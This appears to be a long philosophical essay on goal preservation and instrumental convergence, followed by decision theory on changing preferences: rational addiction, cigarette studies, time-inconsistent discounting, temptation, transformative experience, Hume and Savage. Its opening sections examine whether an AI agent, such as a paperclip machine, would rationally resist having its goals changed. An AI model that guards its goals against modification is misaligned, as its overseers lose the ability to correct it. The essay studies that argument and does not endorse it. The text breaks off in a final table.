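People who defend goal preservation usually take the fixed standard for granted, as *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) does in discussing a paperclip machine that considers preserving ecosystems instead. Some readers of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thought it must be about a short-sighted agent. Suppose a paperclip machine can take either of two actions. Both make ten paperclips immediately, but one also replaces the machine's goal with making cakes. If the machine looks only at the next step, the actions tie. If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it should avoid the action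 that changes its goal. Looking two steps ahead is usually enough to break the tie, although a machine with no wire left might change its goal for a while without losing any paperclips, because it couldn't make them anyway.

Southan replies that an agent's foresight is irrelevant, and he denies assuming the shifting standard. He claims only that dropping a goal leaves the agent with no unsatisfied goal, not that it satisfies the agent. He suggests that the agent might judge the future by its present goal but regard a failure as irrelevant if it comes when the agent no longer has that goal.

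One of Southan's examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Judged by Monday's goal, she has failed once. But he counts only failures to achieve a goal she has at the time, so she has no failures, the same as if she had kept the goal and eaten the cake.

This third way of keeping score doesn't reward easy goals. If Marian can be sure of finishing the wall, she will have zero failures whether she paints it or loses interest in it, so she may do either. But this treats a goal rather like a debt. Someone who pays a debt and someone whose creditor cancels it both end up owing nothing, and neither is better off for having owed money.

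Some wants matter only while they last. A man who plans to get a glass of water if he is still thirsty after his walk loses nothing if his thirst goes away. The stamp collector's utility, however, rises with each stamp she gets, so her aim is to get stamps rather than to avoid wanting stamps she lacks. Even if we count only the stamps she acquires while she still cares about them, keeping her aim gives her 80 and taking the pill on the first day gives her none.

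### What it takes to have a goal

So under expected-utility theory's definition, the collector would be irrational to take the pill. To defend her, Southan and colleagues would have to say that a person can have a goal without having preferences like hers.

Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. He doubts that a final goal must also come with the kind of concern that Gandhi has about murder or an egoist has about his own pleasure. He argues that we know too little about what a superintelligent machine would be like to assume that it would care about things as people do.

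One of his critics objects that this takes away what makes something a goal. If an employee tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report, but she has no desire to finish it, she hasn't described a goal and may be lying. She might mean that she will finish it if nothing more appealing comes up, in which case she has only a slight desire to finish it. On this view, wanting something includes being disposed to choose whatever seems likely to bring it about. An agent with that disposition will resist losing a goal whenever it sees that losing it would make achieving it less likely.

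The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes a suggestion that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to intend or desire something. On this view, someone who never took any steps towards a blue wall, however easy, would not count as wanting one. Marian clearly wanted one, since she bought paint and spent a day on a ladder. But a tendency can have exceptions, so the suggestion doesn't rule out her letting the aim go. It does make it harder to describe an agent that has final goals but is routinely indifferent to losing them.

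Another participant in the discussion separates what an agent wants from how it treats its future wants. Two agents may both want to destroy buildings, but one judges its whole future by that want, while the other judges each moment by what it wants at the time. We tend to describe both as having the same goal, and ordinary language has no good word for the difference. He thinks artificial agents that preserve their goals are plausible, partly because people roughly do so and engineers have no good plan for building very useful agents that don't.

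Southan finds this plausible too, but points out that it is a different argument. Its prediction that agents will preserve their goals is based on what people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold even for an agent unlike anything we know. That conclusion follows from expected-utility theory alone only if every such agent judges the future by what it wants now, and an agent could be intelligent without doing so.

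### Dropping the end instead of taking the means

Marian's case looks different if we think about her intentions instead of her utilities. Philosophers disagree about what it is irrational to do when one intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it. On the narrow-scope view, anyone who intends the end and has that belief is rationally required to intend the means. The wide-scope view, whose best-known defender is John Broome, puts the whole conditional inside the requirement:

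Rationality requires that (if you intend the end and believe the means is necessary, you intend the means).

As Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, puts it, you must either intend the means or else not intend the end.

The difference matters for a man who intends to poison his uncle and believes that he needs arsenic to do it. On the narrow-scope view, rationality requires him to intend to buy some. We could avoid this result by saying that people have reason to take means only to ends that they ought to have, but then we couldn't explain what is rational about clever planning for a bad end, as Rippon points out in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*. On the wide-scope view, the requirement prohibits only keeping both the intention and the belief while not intending to get arsenic, so he can satisfy it by giving up the murder.

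This seems to help Southan and colleagues, because it means that an agent can be means-rational by giving up an end. If Marian looks at the wall on the first morning, decides that she doesn't want it blue after all and goes to the beach, she violates no requirement of means-rationality.

In the example, though, she still intends to paint the wall blue while declining to press a button that she believes is necessary. The wide-scope view prohibits exactly this combination, which lasts until she loses the aim overnight. Losing the aim ends her incoherence but doesn't excuse it, just as the poisoner's arrest would end his incoherence without making it rational for him to have forgotten the arsenic.

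Marian's painting is also strange, because she knows on day one that she will never apply the rest of the paint. In a discussion of ends that are permissible but incompatible, *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that taking a necessary but insufficient means to an end is pointless unless one intends to pursue the end. Unless Marian enjoys painting or likes half-blue walls, she is wasting an afternoon. Her choices would fit together if she either pressed the button or stopped painting.

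The wide-scope view doesn't imply that every way of escaping incoherence is equally advisable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists a third way, which is to stop believing that the means is necessary. If Marian persuaded herself, against all the evidence, that she didn't need the button, she would satisfy the requirement, though this seems less rational than pressing it or giving up the wall. Critics of the wide-scope view cite this difference as an objection, but its defenders can reply that other requirements, such as believing what the evidence supports, rule out the third way.

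For an expected-utility maximiser, dropping an end is also less simple than changing a plan. A new plan may serve her preferences better than the old one, whereas the gardening pill would remove the preference by which the collector judges every plan. If she stopped caring about stamps without choosing to, say because of a fever, she wouldn't have done anything irrational. But she would be choosing to take the pill while she still wants stamps. The wide-scope view allows her to lack the aim, but it doesn't follow that she can choose to get rid of it without acting against it.

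### Single moments and stretches of time

Anyone who asks exactly when Marian goes wrong assumes that she does so at some particular moment. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have argued for views on which what rationality requires of a person at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. On these views, what Marian wanted yesterday matters only insofar as it affects her state of mind today.

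On such a view, Marian has done nothing wrong on day two. She needn't finish the wall just to be consistent with the aim she had yesterday, just as a collector who has become a gardener needn't keep collecting stamps. Critics of the timing problem can accept this, because their complaint concerns Marian's state of mind on day one. On that day alone, her decision not to press the button conflicts with her aim and her belief that she must press it to achieve that aim.

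Other philosophers think that judging people one moment at a time can't fully assess their rationality. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's claim that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. His theory starts from actions that take time. *Rational Powers in Action III* uses the example of baking a cake, which has gaps in it because not everything the baker does between weighing the flour and turning off the oven is a means to the cake. Similarly, if Marian is painting a wall over two days, she can stop for lunch or a second coffee without neglecting the wall.

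Suppose Marian's button works until dusk. At three o'clock she still wants a blue wall and means to press the button, but she can just as well do it in a minute. The same is true a minute later. Dusk doesn't fall at any exact moment, so perhaps no single delay prevents her from achieving her aim, yet by nightfall she can no longer achieve it. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian may have been irrational over the afternoon as a whole, even though we can't point to a moment when she failed to take a necessary means. Southan and colleagues then couldn't show that she was rational just by finding each moment of her two days blameless.

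### Do most goals favour their own survival?

So far we have assumed that the agent knows exactly what it wants and what would happen if it stopped wanting it. The instrumental convergence thesis covers agents whose goals we don't know, so its defenders also need to show that keeping a goal is a good idea for most goals an agent might have.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are selected at random from all possible desires, and asks what the agent would then be likely to choose. He finds that rationality biases the agent towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance and give it more choices later. But he finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as survival or acquiring resources.

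The bias is weak. In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that an agent may be biased towards an act in the sense that it is more likely to choose it than some alternatives, yet still be more likely than not to do something else. He also gives an example in which keeping a goal would defeat it. Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent, has a left and a right button and wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing either button changes her goal to pressing the other one as many times as possible. If she insisted on always keeping her present goal, she could never press the left button.

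Gallow distinguishes whether something would be useful to have from whether it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things. Goals may likewise be worth keeping but not worth much trouble to protect. If the collector had to give up too many stamps for the lock that kept the pill out of her tea, she would leave the kitchen unlocked and take the risk, while caring no less about her collection.

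Gallow asks which choices serve the desires an agent has when it chooses. His findings are therefore about how often keeping a goal serves those desires, and someone who accepts the timing problem could agree with all of them.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions an earlier step. On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Arguments like Bostrom's therefore need an account of promotion that supports the claim that certain actions promote almost any goal.

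Sharadin considers two kinds of account, one based on probability and the other on whether an action fits the goal. He concludes that neither supports Bostrom's alarming conclusions, and that accepting either weakens the case for them. He examines one action in detail, acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources. He says his argument can be adapted to other dangerous behaviour, such as acquiring extreme power or influence, but he doesn't work through the case of an agent protecting its goals.

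That case may be easier for Bostrom. A huge stock of steel is no use for many goals, and whether it is worth getting depends on what else the agent wants. Having a goal is more closely connected to achieving it, because an agent that stops wanting something will usually stop working for it. But the strength of that connection varies between goals. Marian's wall needs another day of her work, so finishing it depends on her still wanting it tomorrow. If she had paid a decorator in advance, the wall would still be painted blue even if she lost all interest in it overnight.

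## How should an agent choose when it foresees that its preferences will change?

Marian could protect her aim from her later self by paying a decorator in advance, but it isn't obvious that people should always protect their present wants this way. Whether they should depends partly on why the wants will change. Some wants grow because people indulge them, and people can plan for that growth without changing their minds about anything.

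### Wants that grow as people indulge them

Economists' closest account of obsession is the theory of rational addiction. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy claim that even strong addictions usually come from forward-looking choices and stable preferences. They say people can be addicted to work, music, television and religion as well as heroin and cigarettes, so their theory should also cover the chess player.

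In their model, her utility at any moment depends on how much chess she plays (c), how much she consumes of everything else (y), and a stock (S) that her past chess has built up:

u(y, c, S).

Playing adds to the stock, and a fixed proportion of it, δ, fades in each period. The stock therefore changes at the rate

c − δS.

A larger stock makes another hour of chess worth more to her. If the addiction is harmful, a larger stock also lowers her utility or earnings, so she can want the next game more than ever and still be worse off than if she had never learned to play.

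She foresees all this. When she considers another hour of chess, she counts the future harm as part of its price. Past chess makes her play more now only if the pull of the habit outweighs this growing cost, which happens when

(σ + 2δ)·a > b.

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, a measures how much a larger stock adds to the value of another hour, and b measures how quickly the harm from adding to the stock grows with its size. Addiction is more likely when she is impatient or the stock fades quickly, because both make the future harm count for less.

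A small difference in the starting stock can lead to a large difference in how much someone plays later. Suppose half the stock fades each year, and the best plan for a rather impatient player is to play 0.6S − 2 hours a week, where S is her stock. With a stock of 20 she plays 10 hours, which exactly replaces what fades, so she could play that much indefinitely. With a stock of 22 she plays 11.2 hours, slightly more than the 11 that fade, so her stock grows and she plays more the next year. After ten years she plays about 13 hours. If she had started with a stock of 18, she would be down to about 7 hours by then and on her way to giving up.

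Becker and Murphy use unstable balances of this kind to explain why many people smoke heavily or not at all, but few smoke lightly. They also explain how a temporary strain can have permanent effects. A soldier who takes heroin during a war may build up a large enough stock of past use to continue after he comes home, although he would never have started in peacetime.

The same theory can explain abrupt quitting. Suppose that playing heavily this year and next is worth 10 to the chess player, playing in neither year is worth 8, and playing in only one is worth 3, because chess is much less rewarding without the habit. She plays in both years. If a new job reduces the value of doing so to 7, her best plan is to stop completely rather than cut down gradually. Becker and Murphy conclude that rational people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey", accepting a large short-term loss for a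 larger gain later.

Becker and Murphy's "A Theory of Rational Addiction" is skeptical of smokers who say they want to quit but can't. It compares them to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and takes both to mean that they will change once they find a way to make the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The paper also denies that its theory implies every addict is happy. Many people become addicted because of a divorce or a death, and would be even unhappier without the drug.

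The chess player's ranking of combinations of y, c and S stays the same throughout, and only S changes. Her growing desire is therefore not a change in what she wants for its own sake, and by her own standards she never has a reason to resist it.

This description is almost too flexible, since we could explain nearly any change of taste by supposing that some hidden stock had grown, just as we could defend the independence axiom by adding regret to the outcomes. Under the theory, people can be rational even if they ignore the future entirely, which Becker and Murphy admit is a weak use of the word. The theory is informative only if it predicts something that a simpler account of habit doesn't.

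### Cigarettes and milk

One such prediction is that smokers who look ahead will smoke less this year if they expect cigarettes to cost more next year, because a habit is worth less to them if they will soon cut down. Myopic smokers, who ignore the future, would respond only to past and present prices.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested this on cigarette sales in the United States. In their 1990 working paper, they describe 1,516 annual figures for packs sold per person in each state between 1955 and 1985. Cigarette taxes differed from state to state and changed over time, so prices did too. Their basic equation was

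Cₜ = θ·Cₜ₋₁ + βθ·Cₜ₊₁ + γ·Pₜ + other factors,

where C is consumption, P is the price, and β is the weight that smokers give next year relative to this one. If smokers are myopic, the coefficient on next year's consumption should be zero.

Smoking might be high for several years in a row because of some lasting influence that the data don't record, such as local fashion. This could make past and future smoking seem to affect present smoking when they don't. The researchers therefore used past and future prices to predict smoking in the neighbouring years, and put those predictions into the equation. They estimated these effects of a 10% price rise:

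| Price rise | When smoking falls | Fall in smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | In the short run | 4% |
| Permanent | In the long run | 7.5% |
| One year only | In that year | 3% |
| One year only | In the year before | 0.7% |
| One year only | In the year after | 1.5% |

The 0.7% fall in the year before is the evidence of foresight. However, the estimates implied a β between 0.31 and 0.64, which would mean that smokers cared at most about two thirds as much about next year as about this one. Becker and colleagues thought this implausibly low and suggested that smokers can't predict prices perfectly, which would make future prices appear to matter less than they do. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more myopically than others.

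Auld and Grootendorst (2004) raised a more damaging objection in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*. They applied the standard method to Canadian data and found that milk, eggs and oranges also looked rationally addictive, and that milk seemed more addictive than cigarettes. Their simulations showed that the method tends to find addiction in any product whose consumption changes slowly from year to year. But people may buy about as much milk this year as last year without having a habit, and they certainly aren't planning one.

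Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the equation. They replace next year's consumption with next year's price, so that they don't use one year's consumption to explain another's when both may have the same hidden cause. With the same Canadian data, they find foresight in cigarette buyers but not in milk buyers. Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, also thought the earlier results "very fragile", and looked instead at tax rises that American states had enacted but not yet imposed. They found that cigarette consumption fell after the rises were announced. This is good evidence that some smokers look ahead, especially since smokers might have been expected to stock up before the taxes rose.

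But a smoker can foresee her future choices without having consistent preferences. She may cut down today because she expects that tomorrow, whatever she now intends, she will smoke more than she now thinks she should. Gruber and Kőszegi built a version of the theory with smokers of this kind, and Dragone and Raggi point out that no sharp test can distinguish it from the original using such data. The cigarette studies therefore don't show whether smokers are carrying out a plan they still agree with or struggling against themselves.

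### Preferences that reverse with time

Suppose a person values a reward of size A, available after a delay of D days, at

A/(1 + D).

She can have 10 on a certain day or 15 the day after. Her preference depends on when we ask her:

| When she compares them | Value of 10 | Value of 15 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| On the day | 10 | 7.5 |
| One day ahead | 5 | 5 |
| Ten days ahead | 0.91 | 1.25 |

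Ten days ahead, she plans to wait for the 15, but when the day comes, she takes the 10. She has learned nothing new, and she still discounts delays in the same way. Her choice changes because the rewards are closer, and the extra day matters more to her when it starts now than when it is far away.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that when discounting depends on delay, people can be sure of sticking to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate, so that each day's delay multiplies a reward's value by the same number k. A reward of 10 in D days is then worth 10kᴰ now, and a reward of 15 a day later is worth 15kᴰ⁺¹. The 15 is worth more whenever k is above 2/3, however far away the rewards are. Someone who looks forward to champagne on her birthday gives extra weight to a date rather than a delay. She has no reason to change her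 mind as the date approaches, because it is still her birthday.

A person whose plans do change can fail to notice the pattern, plan around it, or bind herself. To compare these responses, suppose the person who divides by 1 + D can take a prize of 10 today, 18 tomorrow or 33 the day after. Today those are worth 10, 9 and 11 to her, so she prefers to wait for the 33. But tomorrow the 18 will be worth 18 to her and the 33 will be worth 16.5 (33/2), so she will take the 18.

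If she doesn't foresee that her preferences will change, she waits today and ends up with the 18, which is the worst of the three by today's standards. If she does foresee it, she knows that waiting won't get her the 33, because she would later choose the 18, so she takes the 10. The best plan by today's standards would be to make it impossible to take the 18, and she would give up as much as one unit of today's utility for a lock that did so.

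Strotz begins his article with Homer's Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begged to be let go. People also bind themselves in more ordinary ways. Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control* mentions the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people often bought coal or alcohol in small amounts at higher prices instead of keeping a cheaper stock at home.

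Strotz doesn't think people ought to follow an old plan just because it was once the best one. He finds nothing obviously irrational in such a conflict with oneself, provided one takes it into account. Still, Ulysses had a reason to trust the plan he made beforehand. He would want to steer towards the Sirens only while he could hear them, and if he survived he would be glad of the ropes. An obsession that lasts thirty years is harder to dismiss as a passing disturbance.

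### Temptation without a change of mind

People can also want to restrict their own choices without expecting their preferences to reverse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger but knows that she will crave the hamburger if it is on the menu. In their theory, she has a single, consistent ranking of menus, which depends partly on how hard it is to resist the temptations on each one.

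The theory uses two utility functions. One, u, represents how she ranks meals when she has no alternative, and the other, v, represents how much they tempt her. The value of a menu M is

U(M) = max(u + v) − max(v),

where each maximum is over the meals in M. She chooses the meal with the highest u + v. Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3.

- A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 10.
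- A menu with only the hamburger is worth 4.
- A menu with both is worth 7. She still chooses the vegetarian meal, since 10 beats 7, but resisting the hamburger costs her 3.

She would therefore rather go to a vegetarian restaurant, even though she would eat the same lunch in either place. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would give in and eat it, because its total would be 12, compared with 10 for the vegetarian meal. The menu with both would then be worth only 4, no more than the hamburger alone.

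If the gamblers who asked the Montréal casino to ban them were following consistent plans of the kind Becker and Murphy describe, the ban would be pointless, because they could simply stay at home. On Strotz's account, a gambler who asks for a ban is binding a later self who will want something else, so the ban helps one self at the expense of another. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, he may be sparing himself the effort of resisting temptation, and the ban makes him better off by the only preference ranking he has.

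Gul and Pesendorfer's theory assumes that only the most tempting option on a menu takes effort to resist, so adding a slightly less tempting cake would make no difference to someone already resisting a hamburger. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini object that such assumptions rule out plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer concede that temptations might add up, and say they excluded this to stay close to the standard theory.

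### When preferences really change

According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean changes of mind like procrastination. But people can also come to care about different things. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023), a child who wanted to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer being a tax accountant. She may have learned something about fires and taxes, but Strohmaier and Messerli argue that new information doesn't explain every such change.

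Such changes can still have a structure. In the reason-based decision theory of Franz Dietrich and Christian List, an agent has a fixed ranking of combinations of reasons, but different reasons motivate her at different times. Suppose that a season of tournaments offers the chess player a chance of winning, while a season at home offers company and rest. She ranks company and rest together above winning, but winning above company alone. As long as all three reasons motivate her, she stays at home. If rest stops mattering to her, she goes to the tournaments, although she weighs winning against company as before.

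The model limits how losing interest in rest can change her other preferences. For example, the loss can't affect how she ranks two tournaments that offer no rest. Strohmaier and Messerli give a similar example of a philosopher who no longer cares about intellectual work. He might sensibly come to prefer carpentry, but probably not mathematical logic.

Because preferences must be transitive, changing one can also require changing others. If the chess player has always preferred her friends to her savings, and her savings to chess, she can't just move chess above her friends. She must also put it above her savings or start preferring her savings to her friends. If she notices that her preferences have become cyclic, she may change them again. Not every model covers every kind of change. For example, reason-based decision theory doesn't cover an agent who fills a gap in her preferences, like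 the woman who thinks for a month before choosing law over poetry.

A model of this kind could help an agent predict what she will want, but she would still have to decide how much those future wants should count now.

### Which preferences should count?

Before the chess player becomes devoted to the game, an academy offers her a place for ten years. She knows that if she accepts, chess will crowd out nearly everything else, and that after the first year she will be glad of it. For now, she would rather have a balanced life, even taking into account how much she would come to enjoy a life of chess.

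Suppose she now values a balanced year at 6 and a year of constant chess at 2. As a devoted player, she would value the chess year at 9 and the balanced year at 1. If she stays at home, her preferences won't change.

If only her present preferences count, joining is worth 20 and staying is worth 60, so she should stay. This is the collector's reason for refusing the gardening pill. This standard is based on what she cares about when she chooses, and her later wants are only facts to plan around. If she couldn't avoid becoming a devoted player, then by the same standard she should lock up her savings now so that she couldn't later spend them on chess.

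Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a famous case. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit large estates, and expects to be more conservative by then. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. He binds his later self as Ulysses did, but that later self will hold his new views for years and won't be grateful for having been bound.

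The chess player could instead judge each year by the preferences she has during it. Joining is then worth 83, with 2 for the first year and 9 for each of the other nine. Staying is still worth 60, so she should join. This method gives weight to her later preferences but almost none to her present objection. It is the shifting standard from Marian's case, and it has the same flaw of favoring aims that are easy to satisfy. It also implies that Gandhi should take the pill if he would enjoy killing enough.

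The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He compares a person's selves at different times to the members of a group, and argues that she should choose by a weighted average of their utilities. If w is the weight on her present self and the rest goes to the devoted player she would become, the ten years at the academy are worth

20w + 90(1 − w).

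The devoted player would value those ten years at 90. If she stayed home, both selves would value the ten years at 60, because she would still have her present preferences. So she should join if w is less than 3/7, or about 43%.

| Which preferences count? | Value of joining | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present ones only | 20 | 60 | Stay |
| Those she has in each year | 83 | 60 | Join |
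| Weighted, with 30% on the present | 69 | 60 | Join |
| Weighted, with 60% on the present | 48 | 60 | Stay |

The choice clearly depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting them. It seems natural to give more weight to a future self who shares more of one's present concerns, but this would count against the kind of change that an all-consuming pursuit brings. He also thinks past selves can deserve some weight. That is plausible when a woman has spent years saving for something she has only just stopped wanting, but less plausible when an accountant remembers that she once wanted to drive a fire engine.

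A deeper problem is that utilities have no absolute size, so we could equally halve all the numbers for the devoted player. Joining then scores only 42.5 when each year is judged by its own preferences, and 37.5 on the average that gives the present 30% of the weight, so both standards favour staying at home. Only the standard that relies on present preferences is unaffected, because it doesn't involve adding one self's utilities to another's.

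One remedy Pettigrew considers is to find something that matters equally to both selves and use it as a common unit. If avoiding a month of toothache is as important to the devoted player as it is to her now, for example, we can measure everything else in months of toothache. This seems reasonable for a person whose life changes in some ways and not in others. But her choices show only how each self compares toothache with other things, not whether it matters equally to both, and a woman obsessed with chess might care less about toothache than she did before.

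The compromise would also favor taking Gandhi's pill if the present self had a small enough weight, because nothing in a weighted average excludes a preference for murder. Relying on present preferences is safer if the agent thinks her values are sound, but it is a poor standard if she suspects they are narrow.

### Choosing without knowing what one will want

We have assumed that the chess player knows what she would care about after a year at the academy. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often can't know this when they make their most important choices. Some experiences change what a person cares about, and she can learn what they are like only by having them. Paul's examples include having a child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Friends who are vampires may say that it is wonderful, but a human can't imagine it well enough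 to judge.

This differs from ordinary uncertainty about what will happen. The chess player may know her timetable, her likely results and how rarely she will see her friends. If Paul is right, she still can't assign a utility to that life by imagining herself in it, because she has never wanted anything in that way.

One reply, which Pettigrew has defended, is that she can treat her future utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose she puts 30% of the weight on her present self. She thinks she will probably become a devoted player who values the ten years at 90, but she might become a disappointed one who values them at 30. If p is the probability of devotion, joining is worth

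0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (90p + 30(1 − p)),

which is more than 60 only if p is above about 79%. She could estimate p by asking former students how they feel.

Paul doubts that relying on other people's reports is a satisfactory way to decide how to live. The chess player would give up choosing from her own understanding of what her life would be like, and she can't be sure that she resembles those people. Paul suggests that she might instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. That is a reason for some people, but it does little to help the chess player decide whether the discovery is worth ten years.

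Former students' reports seem worth having even if they can't convey what the experience is like. If most former students were miserable, it would be strange for a prospective student to ignore this just because she couldn't imagine their misery. The reports are weakest as evidence when everyone ends up content, since people who stayed at home might be just as content.

How much Paul's problem matters also depends on which preferences count. Someone who gives weight to her later preferences has to know or guess what they will be and how strong they will be. Someone who relies only on her present preferences has to predict what she will do, but she needs to predict what it will be like only if she cares about that now. The chess player does care what it will be like, so she can't avoid the problem entirely. The collector, who cares only about stamps, can compare having 80 of them with having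 20 without any idea of what it is like to love a garden.

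## Can reason criticise what an agent wants for its own sake?

The collector's family might give up on pills and bribes and try to argue with her instead. To show that caring only about stamps is irrational, they would have to answer David Hume, who thought that reasoning alone could never oppose a desire. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

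Hume argues that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and that neither moves anyone who doesn't already care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and he learns from the arithmetic only how much money he needs. Hume infers that if reasoning can't start us towards something, it can't hold us back from it either, because only a contrary impulse can do that.

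Hume adds that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world. The belief that a shop is open is false if the shop is closed, but anger can't conflict with the truth any more than thirst can. This is why he says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

Hume does allow us to call a passion unreasonable if it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if it leads us to choose means that won't work. Even then, he thinks the fault lies in the judgement. If he longs for a fruit because he expects it to be delicious, he will stop longing for it once someone convinces him that it isn't. The collector might similarly lose interest in a stamp on learning that it was a forgery. But if her beliefs are true and she bids sensibly, Hume would not call her desire unreasonable.

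Hume thinks that when people say reason tells them to resist an obsession, they are describing another desire, one so calm that they mistake it for reasoning. On his view, when the chess player leaves the board and goes to bed, a calm desire for health has prevailed over a violent desire for another game. He calls this strength of mind, and says that nobody has it all the time.

Hume is more permissive than expected-utility theory. He says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good, and someone with cyclic preferences needn't believe anything false. Modern Humeans usually also require an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other, but they don't restrict their content. An agent who accepts this requirement may have to change one of her preferences.

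### Savage changes a preference

This happened to Leonard Savage, who had built his own theory on such requirements. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount how Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices during a lunch break at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives them in dollars:

- **Choice 1:** $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
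- **Choice 2:** an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, with nothing otherwise in either case.

Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second, the same pattern that violates independence when the sums are smaller. No utility function fits both preferences. Let winning nothing have utility 0, $2,500,000 utility 1, and $500,000 utility u. His first preference requires u to be greater than 0.1 + 0.89u, so 0.11u must be greater than 0.1. His second requires 0.11u to be less than 0.1.

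He later thought about the choices again by imagining a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Choice 1, riskier | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Choice 2, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Choice 2, riskier | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference which option he picked in either choice. So he considered only tickets 1 to 11, where the two choices are identical. In both, he had to decide whether to exchange a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He consulted what he called his "purely personal taste" and found that he would keep the gift, so he switched to the safer option in the second choice. He still felt drawn to his old preference, but thought that he had corrected an error.

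Savage had to change one of his preferences to be consistent, but consistency didn't determine which one. If he had preferred to gamble with the gift, he could have kept his preference in the second choice and reversed the one in the first. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about cyclic preferences. Noticing the cycle isn't enough to work out which preference to give up.

Savage compares his error to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage concludes that the temptation was a mistake. But the man could instead conclude that he had been too reluctant to spend money on radios.

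He could even keep both attitudes and reject the requirement that they agree. Savage accepts that anyone who still has Allais's preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle they violate. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put Allais's choices to 29 people, and 59% of them answered as Savage first had. Each group then read an argument for changing its answers, but most people in both groups kept them.

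The experiment was too small to generalise from, but it does show that an argument Savage found convincing can fail to persuade others. Mongin (2017) suggests reviving a method from the 1970s, when a few researchers inspired by Allais asked subjects to explain their choices. Such explanations can help distinguish people who can defend an odd pair of choices from those who hadn't noticed the conflict.

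Savage's method could help a collector who bids $90 for a stamp because she has already spent $2,000 that day, though she would never make a special trip to buy it at that price. But the collector whose utility is the number of her stamps has no conflicting preferences for the method to correct. She also passes a test by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, which Dietrich and colleagues discuss. He defines behaviour as rational for a person if she doesn't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it, and this collector has seen the analysis and still wants more stamps.

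### Preferences about preferences

Some people with an obsession object to it themselves. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. A willing addict is glad to be moved by it. Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him a wanton. He may be very good at working out how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be the sort of person who takes it.

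Around the same time, the economist Amartya Sen suggested that people can rank whole preference rankings. Someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more is doing this. Richard Jeffrey fitted such wishes into decision theory in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). In his theory, an agent ranks propositions, so she can rank "I prefer smoking to abstaining" as well as "I smoke".

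A single utility function can therefore include preferences about preferences. Suppose the chess player craves late-night games, and her utilities are as follows:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| She indulges the craving | 5 |
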